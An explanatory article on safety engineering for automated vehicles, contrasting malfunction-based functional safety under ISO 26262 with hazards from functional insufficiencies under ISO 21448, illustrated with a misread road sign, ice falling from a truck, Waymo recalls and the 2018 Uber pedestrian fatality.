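# Hazards Without Malfunction in Highly Automated Systems

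## How safety engineering came to centre on malfunction

Safety engineering, the discipline of designing machines so that they do not injure people, developed around malfunctions. The engineer's job is to make failures such as a leaking brake line, a dead sensor or a crashed program rare, and to keep people from getting hurt when they happen. Highly automated systems have drawn attention to another kind of danger, in which nothing malfunctions. A car on a motorway may brake hard because its software has classified a road sign as a vehicle ahead, even though every sensor, processor and brake is working as designed.

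Cars are a good main example because the industry has set out its safety concepts in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faulty electronics. The newer ISO 21448 complements it by covering hazards that arise without such faults.

### The vocabulary of things going wrong

Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Since no machine is free of risk, the goal in the standards is the absence of "unreasonable risk" rather than of all risk. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context by the moral concepts of their society. Engineers therefore have to work to a limit set by social judgement.

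Three more terms describe how equipment goes wrong. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part or a system fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. If a solder joint cracks in a wheel-speed sensor, for example, the crack is a fault. The brake computer then reads zero speed for a wheel that is turning, which is an error. The computer treats the wheel as locked and releases its brake, and the car's partial loss of braking is a failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) explains that this chain repeats at each level of the machine, because a failure of one component is a fault in the system that contains it.

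Some faults are random. A chip wears out in one car and not in the next, and engineers can estimate how often this happens. Other faults are systematic, meaning that they come from a mistake in design or specification and are present in every copy of the product. All software faults are systematic, since programs do not wear out.

A malfunction is behaviour that departs from the specification because of a hardware or software fault. This boundary is not always clear. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a page from the manual of a safety-analysis program, includes a note that performing a function "as required" is a stronger demand than performing it "as specified", so a failure can result from an incorrect specification. ISO also concedes that one could read gaps in a specification as systematic faults, but separates the two because the countermeasures differ. The narrower usage is clearer, and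 under it a system that faithfully follows a bad specification may be dangerous but does not malfunction.

### Functional safety and its ratings

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. The idea came to the car industry from industrial plants. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the parent standard, IEC 61508, between 1998 and 2000. It was based on a model in which protective functions keep equipment, such as a chemical plant, under control. A plant can have a safety valve that is separate from its ordinary controls. ISO points out that this separation is often impossible in cars, because a vehicle's safety depends on how its control systems behave. ISO published the automotive version, ISO 26262, for passenger cars in 2011 and extended it to trucks, buses and motorcycles in 2018.

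Work under the standard begins with hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers define the system, list the driving situations it operates in, and ask what would happen in each if a function stopped, acted too strongly or acted without being commanded. They then rate each combination of situation and malfunction on three scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
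| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

The exposure rating reflects how often the car is in the driving situation, regardless of how often the part fails. The controllability rating reflects whether the people involved, usually the driver, can still avoid the harm by reacting in time.

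The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). ISO prints the rule as a table of 36 cells, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total is labelled QM, for quality management, which means ordinary good practice is enough.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) applied the procedure for NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, to an ordinary brake system with antilock braking, traction control and electronic stability control. They listed 201 driving situations and rated nine vehicle-level hazards. In one situation, a driver swerves and brakes hard at 100 to 130 km/h, and a malfunction prevents the stability control from activating. The outcome could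 be fatal (S3) and is hard to control (C3), but drivers seldom do this (E2), so the total is 8 and the level is B. Hard braking at medium speed in heavy traffic is far more common (E4). If the car loses control of its forward motion there, the total is 10 and the level is D. Each hazard's final level is the worst it receives in any situation. Unintended deceleration, the hazard in the road-sign case, also ended up at D.

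These letters depend partly on the analysts' judgment. For unintended propulsion, the analysts agreed on severity and exposure but never reached consensus on controllability in a high-speed situation, which one rated C2 and another C3.

Every hazardous event at level A or above leads to a safety goal, and the hardware and software requirements inherit that goal's level. ISO gives the example of an airbag. One hazard is that the airbag fires without a crash, so the safety goal is that it fires only in a crash that requires it. To meet that goal, designers can fit two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two independent firing circuits, and let the charge ignite only if both circuits close, so that one broken accelerometer cannot set off the airbag alone.

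### Methods that start from a failure

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works from the bottom up. The US Department of Defense introduced the term in a 1949 military standard. On a worksheet, analysts list each function of each part, the ways it could fail, the effect of each failure on the whole system, and its possible causes. In the full procedure, they also estimate how likely each cause is and how likely existing checks are to detect it. Becker and colleagues stopped after the causes because they were studying a generic system and had no specific design to provide figures. They found 86 failure modes and 195 potential faults. In one failure mode, the control module commands too much pressure at the rear wheels, and the possible causes include a short circuit, a loose connector and corrupted software parameters.

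A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst puts the event to avoid at the top, such as total loss of braking, and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Most of the junctions in the tree are OR gates or AND gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the inputs does, so small probabilities roughly add up. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the inputs do, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Most light vehicles have a split brake system, in which two or more hydraulic subsystems each deliver pressure to the brake pads, and a leak in one leaves the others working. Total loss through leaks therefore sits above an AND gate, while each subsystem has its own OR gate for a burst hose, a failed seal and so on. Given failure rates for the parts at the bottom, the analyst can calculate a rate for the event at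 the top.

Both methods suited brakes and airbags well. Everyone knows what a brake should do when the driver presses the pedal. The parts are few enough to list, they fail in ways that mechanics and researchers have seen many times, and adding a duplicate part often removes most of the danger. In such a system, being safe is almost the same as meeting the specification. ISO excludes airbags and stability control from the intended use of ISO 21448 because engineers already have well-established and trusted ways to verify them.

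### Two brake channels and one road sign

A small calculation shows both the power of this approach and where it stops. Take a car with two brake channels, either of which can stop it. Each fails with probability 10⁻⁴ in a given hour, about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or once in 100 million hours. For functions that run continuously, IEC 61508 sorts systems into four bands by their rate of dangerous failure. A single channel of this kind fails ten times too often for even the lowest band. The pair comes out at the best end of the third band, on the border of the fourth and strictest. Two mediocre parts have made a very good system.

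The result depends heavily on the channels being independent. Suppose that one channel failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as the loss of a shared power supply. Shared causes alone then contribute 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the figure above. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary of the series, calls this a common cause failure and also describes a worse variant, in which the parts fail in the same manner. In one of its examples, two temperature sensors check each other and raise an alarm when their readings differ by 5 °C or more, so there is no alarm if both drift together.

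A single program might control both channels, using a camera to watch the road and commanding braking when it detects a car ahead. If it mistakes a road sign for a car, it sends the command to both channels, and both carry it out promptly. If the probability of this mistake in a given hour is *q*, the probability of unwanted braking is also *q*, however reliable the channels are. A program that errs once in 10,000 hours makes the car brake unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours, whether the car has two channels or ten. (Strictly, the figure is lower by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁸, since the car would not brake if both channels happened to have failed in that hour.) Wiring the channels like the airbag circuits, so that the car brakes only if both agree, would not help either, because both receive the same command.

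This differs from a common cause failure in that nothing has failed. The program may contain no coding mistake, and its designers may have known that it confuses some signs with cars at a small rate and accepted that rate.

An analysis of the brakes alone would not find the problem. Becker and colleagues assumed that the systems sending requests to the brakes were working properly, and they excluded failures that cause incorrect requests. That is a reasonable limit for a study of brakes, but it has the odd result that the brakes in the road-sign example would count as unsafe if they did not act on the request, because the study lists failing to raise brake pressure when another vehicle system requests braking as an unsafe control action.

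ISO deliberately left this class of case out of ISO 26262. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis, states in its scope that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well a function does its job when nothing has failed. The companion standard, ISO 21448, says more directly that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe. The definition of a hazard reflects the same assumption. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by *malfunctioning* behaviour, so a car that brakes for a road sign while all its parts are working presents no hazard under that definition. For ISO 21448, the committee replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

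ISO is now revising the series. Comments on the second working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026, and the draft's scope is still hazards from malfunctioning behaviour.

### Machines that look, decide and drive

The assumption was easy to accept while the driver did the looking and deciding. Engineers describe an automated vehicle as a chain of three steps: sense, plan and act. In sensing, cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar) collect data, which software turns into a picture of the road and the things on it. In planning, other software chooses what the car should do next. In acting, the brakes, steering and motor carry out that choice. A conventional brake system belongs almost entirely to the last step, and an engineer can check it against a plain statement of what it should do. There is no comparably plain statement for the task of recognising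 every vehicle ahead and nothing else. ISO uses a version of the road-sign case as an example and places the weakness in the sensing step, as inaccurate perception or misclassification by an algorithm.

The level of driving automation determines how much of the chain the machine takes over. The six levels come from SAE International, an engineering society, and ISO distinguishes them by who performs each task. In the table, "fallback" means taking over the driving, or bringing the car to a state of reduced risk, when something goes wrong.

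| Level | The system's share | The person's share | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | None of the driving | All of the driving | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed, but not both at once | Everything else, including watching the road and fallback | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | Steering and speed together | Watching the road, responding to events, fallback | Limited |
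| 3, conditional automation | Steering, speed, watching the road and responding | Fallback only, so the person must stay ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high automation | All of the driving, fallback included | None | Limited |
| 5, full automation | As at level 4 | None | No limits |

The main change comes between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, a person watches the road and can, at least in principle, correct the machine. From level 3, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task under set conditions, and nobody needs to watch the road while it does. This also complicates the ratings described earlier, because controllability measures whether people can react in time. In a level 4 car with no one at the wheel, it measures little beyond how well other road users can react.

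The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of conditions for which a driving system is specified. A manufacturer might specify only motorways, in daylight and dry weather, up to a certain speed. ISO also counts the system's own state among these conditions, such as its computing capacity and how well it can perceive. An ODD narrows the problem, because a system specified for motorways need not cope with a school crossing. But people write the ODD in advance, and the conditions it allows can still include things the system may misinterpret, such as road signs on a motorway in dry daylight.

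A car can endanger the people in and around it even when it stays within its operational design domain (ODD) and every part meets its specification. A worksheet of failure modes or a tree of component faults would not include such an event, because both cover only the ways parts can fail.

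## From triggering condition to harm

Under ISO 21448, an engineer tracing an accident in which no part failed starts from a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in what the makers specified or in what the technology can do. The insufficiency may have no effect for years, until the car meets a condition that triggers it. The effects then spread from one component to the whole vehicle, and finally to people on the road.

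### The links of the chain

Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. A specification insufficiency is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign missing from the specification, so the car cannot process it properly. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that has the same effect, such as limited computing power or a short sensor range.

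The case of the misread road sign contains every link. The car's automatic emergency braking software sometimes classifies a sign as a vehicle. This is a performance insufficiency, and it is present in every car of that model on every trip. The triggering condition is whatever makes the software misread a particular sign on the motorway. It might be a large sign on the outside of a bend, directly in line with the car. ISO allows for several conditions that develop gradually, so the bend might matter only once the light begins to fade. The software then reports a vehicle that does not exist. ISO calls this kind of wrong result from one element of the system an output insufficiency.

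So far the car has done nothing unusual. If the braking system acts on the report, the car brakes hard on an open road. This is the hazardous behaviour, a term that applies to the vehicle as a whole. The hazard is the potential for another car to hit it from behind. The braking has no consequences on an empty road, but it creates a hazardous event if another car is close behind. If that car's driver cannot react in time, the resulting injury is the harm. ISO treats the following car and its driver's late reaction as contributing factors and uses the word "source" only for the hazard.

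Some insufficiencies exist at the level of the whole vehicle, which shortens the chain from triggering condition to harm. For example, if the specification of an adaptive cruise control omits a factor that helps determine a safe gap, the car can follow too closely even when every component produces the right output.

Conditions on the road can contribute to harm at two points, first by activating the insufficiency and then by turning the vehicle's behaviour into an injury. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, sort the conditions of a scenario by these two roles. For a car that relies on a camera, an obstacle ahead plays both roles because it changes the image and makes not braking dangerous. The obstacle's colour affects only the image, while the grip of the road surface affects how severe the harm is but not the image.

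ISO therefore distinguishes the *occurrence* of a triggering condition from *exposure* to a scenario in which the hazard can lead to harm. Their probabilities can be multiplied only if the two are independent. Suppose the software misreads a sign once in 10,000 passes, and another car is following closely 10% of the time. If these are unrelated, they coincide once in 100,000 passes. But if the software makes its mistakes mainly in dense traffic, where trucks hide part of the sign, a car is nearly always close behind, and they coincide close to once in 10,000 passes. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), ISO requires engineers to account for this dependence if they use exposure to argue that the risk is low.

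ISO 21448 has no equivalent of ISO 26262's integrity levels A to D. In the initial evaluation, engineers check only whether severity and controllability are each above zero, and they leave out exposure. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) say this could be seen as a step backwards from ISO 26262, and they find no general reason for the change in the standard.

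The basic model largely leaves out time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider a detector that misses a stopped vehicle. If the miss lasts a single camera frame, the car can make up for the lost moment by braking harder, but if the misses continue, it eventually has too little road left to stop. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 40 metres during two seconds of missed detections. They therefore describe dangerous errors as sequences, for instance by the total time for which the detector misses an obstacle during an approach, whether in one stretch or several. A sequence of errors in perception can cause another in the software that predicts what other vehicles will do, and then another in planning. Engineers can check perception against what was really there, but they have no true answer to check prediction and planning against, so they have to judge whether the software accounted for every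 plausible future and chose an acceptable action.

### One weak element or several

A *single-point* functional insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it. A *multiple-point* functional insufficiency does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the present standard, does not define these terms but describes a case that fits them. A detection program recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then discards the result because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian. A separate braking system, with its own sensing and processing, still prevents or softens the collision.

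In that car the program's weakness is multiple-point, because it would lead to harm only if the separate braking system also failed to detect the skateboarder. Without that system, the same weakness would be single-point. ISO notes that the classification depends on the system's architecture, so nobody can determine it from the program alone.

It is tempting to think that a hazard with no malfunction behind it must be emergent, meaning that no component shows it alone. Single-point insufficiencies are counterexamples. Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that needs half a second to respond to an obstacle and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It covers 15 metres before the brakes act and 75 metres while braking, 90 metres in all. If its sensor detects stationary vehicles only from 70 metres away, 55 metres remain for braking, and the speed at impact is

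√(30² − 2 × 6 × 55) = √240 ≈ 15.5 metres per second,

or about 56 km/h. Nothing in this accident emerges from a subtle interaction. One sensor has too short a range for the speed of the car, and an engineer with a data sheet and a pocket calculator could have found the problem. Below about 94 km/h the car would stop in time, and the same sensor would be adequate.

Multiple-point insufficiencies are closer to emergence, because the hazard needs a combination of weaknesses. Even so, each element has its own weakness, which tests of that element could reveal.

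The short-range sensor also shows that the two kinds of functional insufficiency can be hard to tell apart. ISO lists limited perception range as an example of a performance insufficiency, while Czarnecki and Kuwajima list a detection range poorly chosen for the operational design domain as an example of a specification insufficiency. Both classifications are reasonable. The sensor's limit is a specification insufficiency if the designers asked for only 70 metres, but a performance insufficiency if they asked for the best range available and the technology could deliver only 70 metres.

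### Known and unknown scenarios

The causal chain describes one accident at a time, but a car will meet an enormous number of situations. ISO sorts these scenarios into four areas. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, such as a car approaching a sign on a bend, and it is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
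| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car. The sign on the bend is hazardous for a car whose software misclassifies it as a vehicle, but not for one that classifies it correctly. Before anyone has noticed the problem, the scenario lies in area 3. When a test car brakes for the sign and an engineer works out why, it moves to area 2. If the engineers then improve the software, or restrict the system from operating there, it moves to area 1. A successful test programme can therefore enlarge area 2 for a while, which is progress because engineers can now work on the hazardous scenarios it has found.

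In the 2019 text, ISO's aim was to minimise the size of areas 2 and 3 and let area 1 grow. The 2022 edition puts more weight on probability. As Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, engineers are to evaluate whether the risk in area 2 is acceptable, change the system to make known scenarios less likely to cause hazardous behaviour, and do the same for unknown scenarios through an adequate testing and validation strategy. The size of an area on the diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. If a car meets each of a thousand hazardous scenarios once in a billion hours, it has one such encounter per million hours. A single hazardous scenario that it meets once in 10,000 hours produces a hundred times as many encounters.

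The diagram helps to organise work, but it does not help with the hardest part, judging how much remains in area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, points out that ISO provides no method or metric for the number and probability of hazardous scenarios, although it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a deeper objection, that the standard presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before the car goes on the road. ISO partly met this objection in the 2022 edition, which has a new clause on the operation phase and requires manufacturers to define, before release, a process for monitoring cars in the field. ISO thus accepts that area 3 will not be empty when the car is sold, but the manufacturer must still show beforehand that the risk in it is low enough.

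### Ice on a truck

The road-sign case links one insufficiency to one kind of accident, but Putze and colleagues constructed an example in which two insufficiencies lead to the same harm by different routes. An automated car follows a truck with plates of ice on top. The car's sensors have a restricted view of the load, which is a performance insufficiency in sensing. Its designers have also specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for when a load falls from a vehicle ahead, which is a specification insufficiency in planning.

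| Link | Restricted view of the load | Inadequate evasive manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | There are ice plates on the truck | Ice plates fall from the truck |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not adjust its distance | The car carries out the manoeuvre |
| Hazard | Unadjusted distance to the truck | Danger to a vehicle in the next lane, or a dangerously swerving car |
| Possible harm | Injury when ice hits the car | Injury when ice hits the car, when it hits another vehicle or when it rolls over |

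The ice can hit the car even after the car has begun to swerve, because a basic collision-avoidance function may end the swerve early to avoid hitting the vehicle in the next lane. Both insufficiencies appear to be single-point under ISO's definitions, since either can cause hazardous behaviour without the other.

In this example, the hazardous behaviour behind the truck is an omission. The car keeps going as before, and a passenger would notice nothing odd. The fall of the ice has two roles. For the car that is too close, it turns an existing hazard into a hazardous event, while for the evasive manoeuvre it is the triggering condition. A list of "dangerous conditions" that gave each condition a single role would omit one of these roles.

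Putze and colleagues also do not call the collision a hazard, although ISO does in its own examples. They place the hazard earlier, at the unadjusted distance, because emergency braking or another reaction can still help at that point. A study of seat belts and airbags could reasonably start from the collision, since those devices act only once it happens.

An estimate of how likely the ice is to injure someone has to count both routes. A calculation that follows a single chain from harm back to hazardous behaviour will give too low a probability, which matters when engineers use it to set numerical test targets.

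### A circle in the definitions

Putze and colleagues needed their own example partly because they had found that the standard's definitions rely on an undefined term, *hazardous behaviour*. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, and it defines triggering conditions and both kinds of functional insufficiency by their contribution to hazardous behaviour. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines the term. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on finding triggering conditions, notes the same omission in ISO 21448.

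Going by the standard's diagrams, hazardous behaviour is behaviour that may lead to a hazard and that results from a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. But each of those terms is itself defined using hazardous behaviour, so the definition is circular. Strictly speaking, the standard therefore does not define its own subject, the safety of the intended functionality, because it describes this as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies.

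Putze and colleagues begin their repair with harm, whose definition does not depend on any of the other terms. They then take the general definition of a hazard from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, which covers any potential source of harm, whatever its cause. They define hazardous behaviour as "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard". Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies can keep their existing definitions, because they rely on hazardous behaviour, which now has a meaning. Smaller repairs include defining exposure without reference to failure modes and adding the automated system itself to the list of those that may bring a hazardous event under control.

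This gap matters more when people have to count hazardous behaviours than when they have to recognise one. An engineer who watches a car at full speed brake for a road sign can see the problem without a definition. But a manufacturer that promises fewer than a certain number of hazardous behaviours per million hours must be able to say which events count, and an assessor must be able to check. Assessors rely on the standard, and UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires them to be competent in it.

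The repair does not settle such counts by itself. Almost any manoeuvre *can* lead to a hazard, even a gentle lane change, so someone still has to decide how hard and how long a car must brake without cause before the braking is hazardous. ISO's acceptance criteria may include physical limits for a particular behaviour, but its road-sign example gives no values and says only that the car brakes "at X g for Y seconds". Removing the circularity makes the question clear enough to answer, and the answer has to be based on traffic and on people's ability to react.

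### Is a gap in the specification a fault?

One could object that much of this vocabulary is unnecessary, because if engineers forget to specify how a car should treat an uncommon sign, their mistake sounds exactly like a systematic fault. ISO concedes that this reading is possible.

Computer scientists who study dependability have long used the word "fault" broadly enough to support the objection. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error. *Dependability*, a set of University of Pisa lecture slides that draws on that paper, lists three overlapping groups of faults (development, physical and interaction faults) and 31 combinations. The development group includes all faults that arise during development, which is when people write specifications. *Dependability and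 its Threats*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, is more explicit. It says a service failure occurs when a system departs from its specification, and also when it follows a specification that did not adequately describe the system's purpose. By that definition, a car that cannot handle an uncommon sign has failed.

Some engineers who work with ISO 21448 use similar terms. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call functional insufficiencies "safety faults" and hazardous behaviours vehicle-level failures, and they adapt the fault tree to analyse them. The wider vocabulary evidently does not hinder their analysis.

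ISO's reply, that the countermeasures differ, is convincing where the task is to find the problem. To find a coding fault, an engineer compares the program with the specification. That comparison cannot reveal a gap in the specification, because the program and the specification agree. The engineer has to compare the specification with real driving conditions by collecting scenarios, driving test cars and monitoring customers' cars. The reply also holds for performance insufficiencies. A programmer can correct a coding fault permanently, but no one knows how to eliminate every error an image classifier makes, so engineers have to aim for an acceptable error rate.

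It is less convincing for a gap that is already known. The remedy then is to amend the specification, change the system and retest it, much as after any other systematic fault. ISO calls this a functional modification and notes that ISO 26262 would call it a "change".

The problem with the short-range sensor could fall under either standard. If the car's designers require detection at 100 metres and a colleague selects the 70-metre sensor by mistake, the car departs from its specification and the case belongs to ISO 26262. If the designers had asked for 70 metres, it would belong to ISO 21448. The two cars would be physically identical, and both would hit the stationary vehicle at 56 km/h. The distinction is still worth keeping because it helps engineers decide where to look. Checking the cars against their specifications would reveal the problem only in the first. Calling both problems faults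 does no harm as long as nobody concludes that the methods for finding faults will find both.

ISO seems likely to keep the division in the second edition of ISO 21448, which is in preparation. The 2022 edition remains current. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The new version of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage by 3 July 2026, and its scope still excludes "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series".

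## Gaps in what the system was told to do

A specification insufficiency arises when the people who write down what a machine should do leave something out or get something wrong. An airbag's specification can be nearly complete, because the airbag has one task and a limited set of crashes in which to perform it. Nobody has written a complete specification for a car that drives itself on public roads, and there are good reasons to think nobody can.

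### Why nobody can write down all of driving

Safety engineers call public roads an open context because designers cannot fully describe them in advance and they keep changing after the car is on sale. A robot in a fenced-off part of a factory works in a closed context by comparison. Roads are hard to describe partly because their features can combine in so many ways. If 20 features of a street scene matter and each is either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Features such as speed and distance have far more than two values, which raises the number further.

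A general rule can cover any number of situations. "Do not hit people" applies on every street in the world, but engineers cannot build or test a car from that rule alone. They also have to decide what sensor data count as a person, where that person might go next, how hard the car should brake on weak evidence, and what it should do if braking would endanger someone behind. Each decision makes the rule easier to test but more likely to leave something out.

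German traffic law, for example, requires drivers approaching a crosswalk to give way to pedestrians who intend to use it. A human driver judges this intention from how someone stands, looks and moves, but software needs a substitute it can compute. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) starts with the simple assumption that a pedestrian near a crosswalk intends to use it. This assumption is wrong about someone waiting there for a friend, and it does not cover someone who steps into the road some distance from the crosswalk.

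The distance between the law's intention and the computable rule is an instance of the semantic gap. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, take this term from earlier work and define it as the gap between intended and specified functionality. It appears when people's intentions for a system, which are implicit and ambiguous, are more varied than the explicit specification. They give three causes:

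- The environment is complex and unpredictable.
- The system is itself complex and unpredictable, as are its interactions with other machines and with people, including bystanders.
- Decisions pass from a person to a system that lacks the person's understanding of what the decision is about.

Gaps in the specifications caused little trouble in older cars because drivers made the decisions and filled the gaps from general knowledge. A driver who has never read a rule about mattresses on the motorway still knows roughly what to do about one. When an automated system takes over the driver's decisions, someone has to write down what the driver knew, including much that no one had ever put into words.

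More study of the roads would not close the whole gap, because part of it comes from disagreement. Burton and McDermid point out that people have competing objectives and different ideas of how much risk is tolerable, and that some questions about socially acceptable behaviour have no settled answer. For example, an engineer has to choose how long a robotaxi should hold up a line of cars for a pedestrian who may or may not want to cross, even if the public has never agreed on an answer.

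### Four ways to get it wrong

A specification can fail because it omits a case, such as ISO's uncommon road sign. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes what may be another example. Police were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried to overtake them, driving briefly onto the shoulder. Overtaking slow vehicles is normally sensible, and a designer could easily forget that police sometimes drive slowly on purpose.

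Other specifications cover the case but make a false assumption about the world, for instance that a vehicle in a lane will keep moving along it. Designers can also foresee and understand a situation but choose a bad response, like the inadequate swerve away from falling ice. Finally, two reasonable requirements can conflict, and the designers may not have decided which takes priority or may have put the wrong one first. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which concerns school buses, Waymo changed its software in November 2025 because the software had prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way.

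It helps to distinguish these kinds of gaps because engineers find and fix them differently. They find missing cases by watching what happens on real roads. To find a false assumption, someone first has to write it down, which people rarely do with things they take for granted. An analyst may find a badly chosen response by tracing its consequences. A conflict between goals requires a decision that engineers may not be the right people to make.

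### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

All four kinds of gap contributed to the first well-documented pedestrian death in a collision with an automated test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The street lights were on, the road was dry, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. The central reservation had brick paving that looked like a path and signs telling pedestrians not to cross.

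The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software made of her from the car's own records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
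| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The radar detected her in good time, but the car kept going. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for objects of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was to travel along the lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

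It never did so in this case. Worse, whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. The table shows the effect. After every change but the last, the software treated the woman as stationary, and if the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" then lasted a moment, it treated her as traffic moving along the left lane. It placed her in the car's own lane only at the last change, 1.2 seconds before impact. She was walking steadily across the road, and two successive positions would have been enough to show it. A crude rule that anything moving will keep moving in the same way, whatever it is, would probably have predicted the collision seconds earlier.

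At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer the car to the right around the woman in its path. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path, or while the person in the driver's seat took over. It did not warn that person when the second began. After that second, the car would brake if the permitted braking could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because the designers had not provided for hard braking only to reduce the force of an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h.

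The deliberate delay sounds like the decisive mistake, but a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests otherwise. When the emergency began the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres to go. Since deceleration could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, longer than the time left. Had they started at once within those limits, the speed at impact would have been about

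19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.2² ≈ 15.7 metres per second,

or 57 km/h instead of 63. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more than the delay. After the crash Uber raised it to 20 metres per second cubed, and with that value immediate braking would have brought the impact speed a little below 40 km/h. Either way, the four seconds lost to bad path prediction did far more damage than the last one.

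Uber was cautious about braking because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for no reason, as with the misread road sign. It had to balance this risk against the risk of braking too late, and it did so by leaving real emergencies to the person in the driver's seat.

That arrangement depended on an attentive operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at the remaining one.

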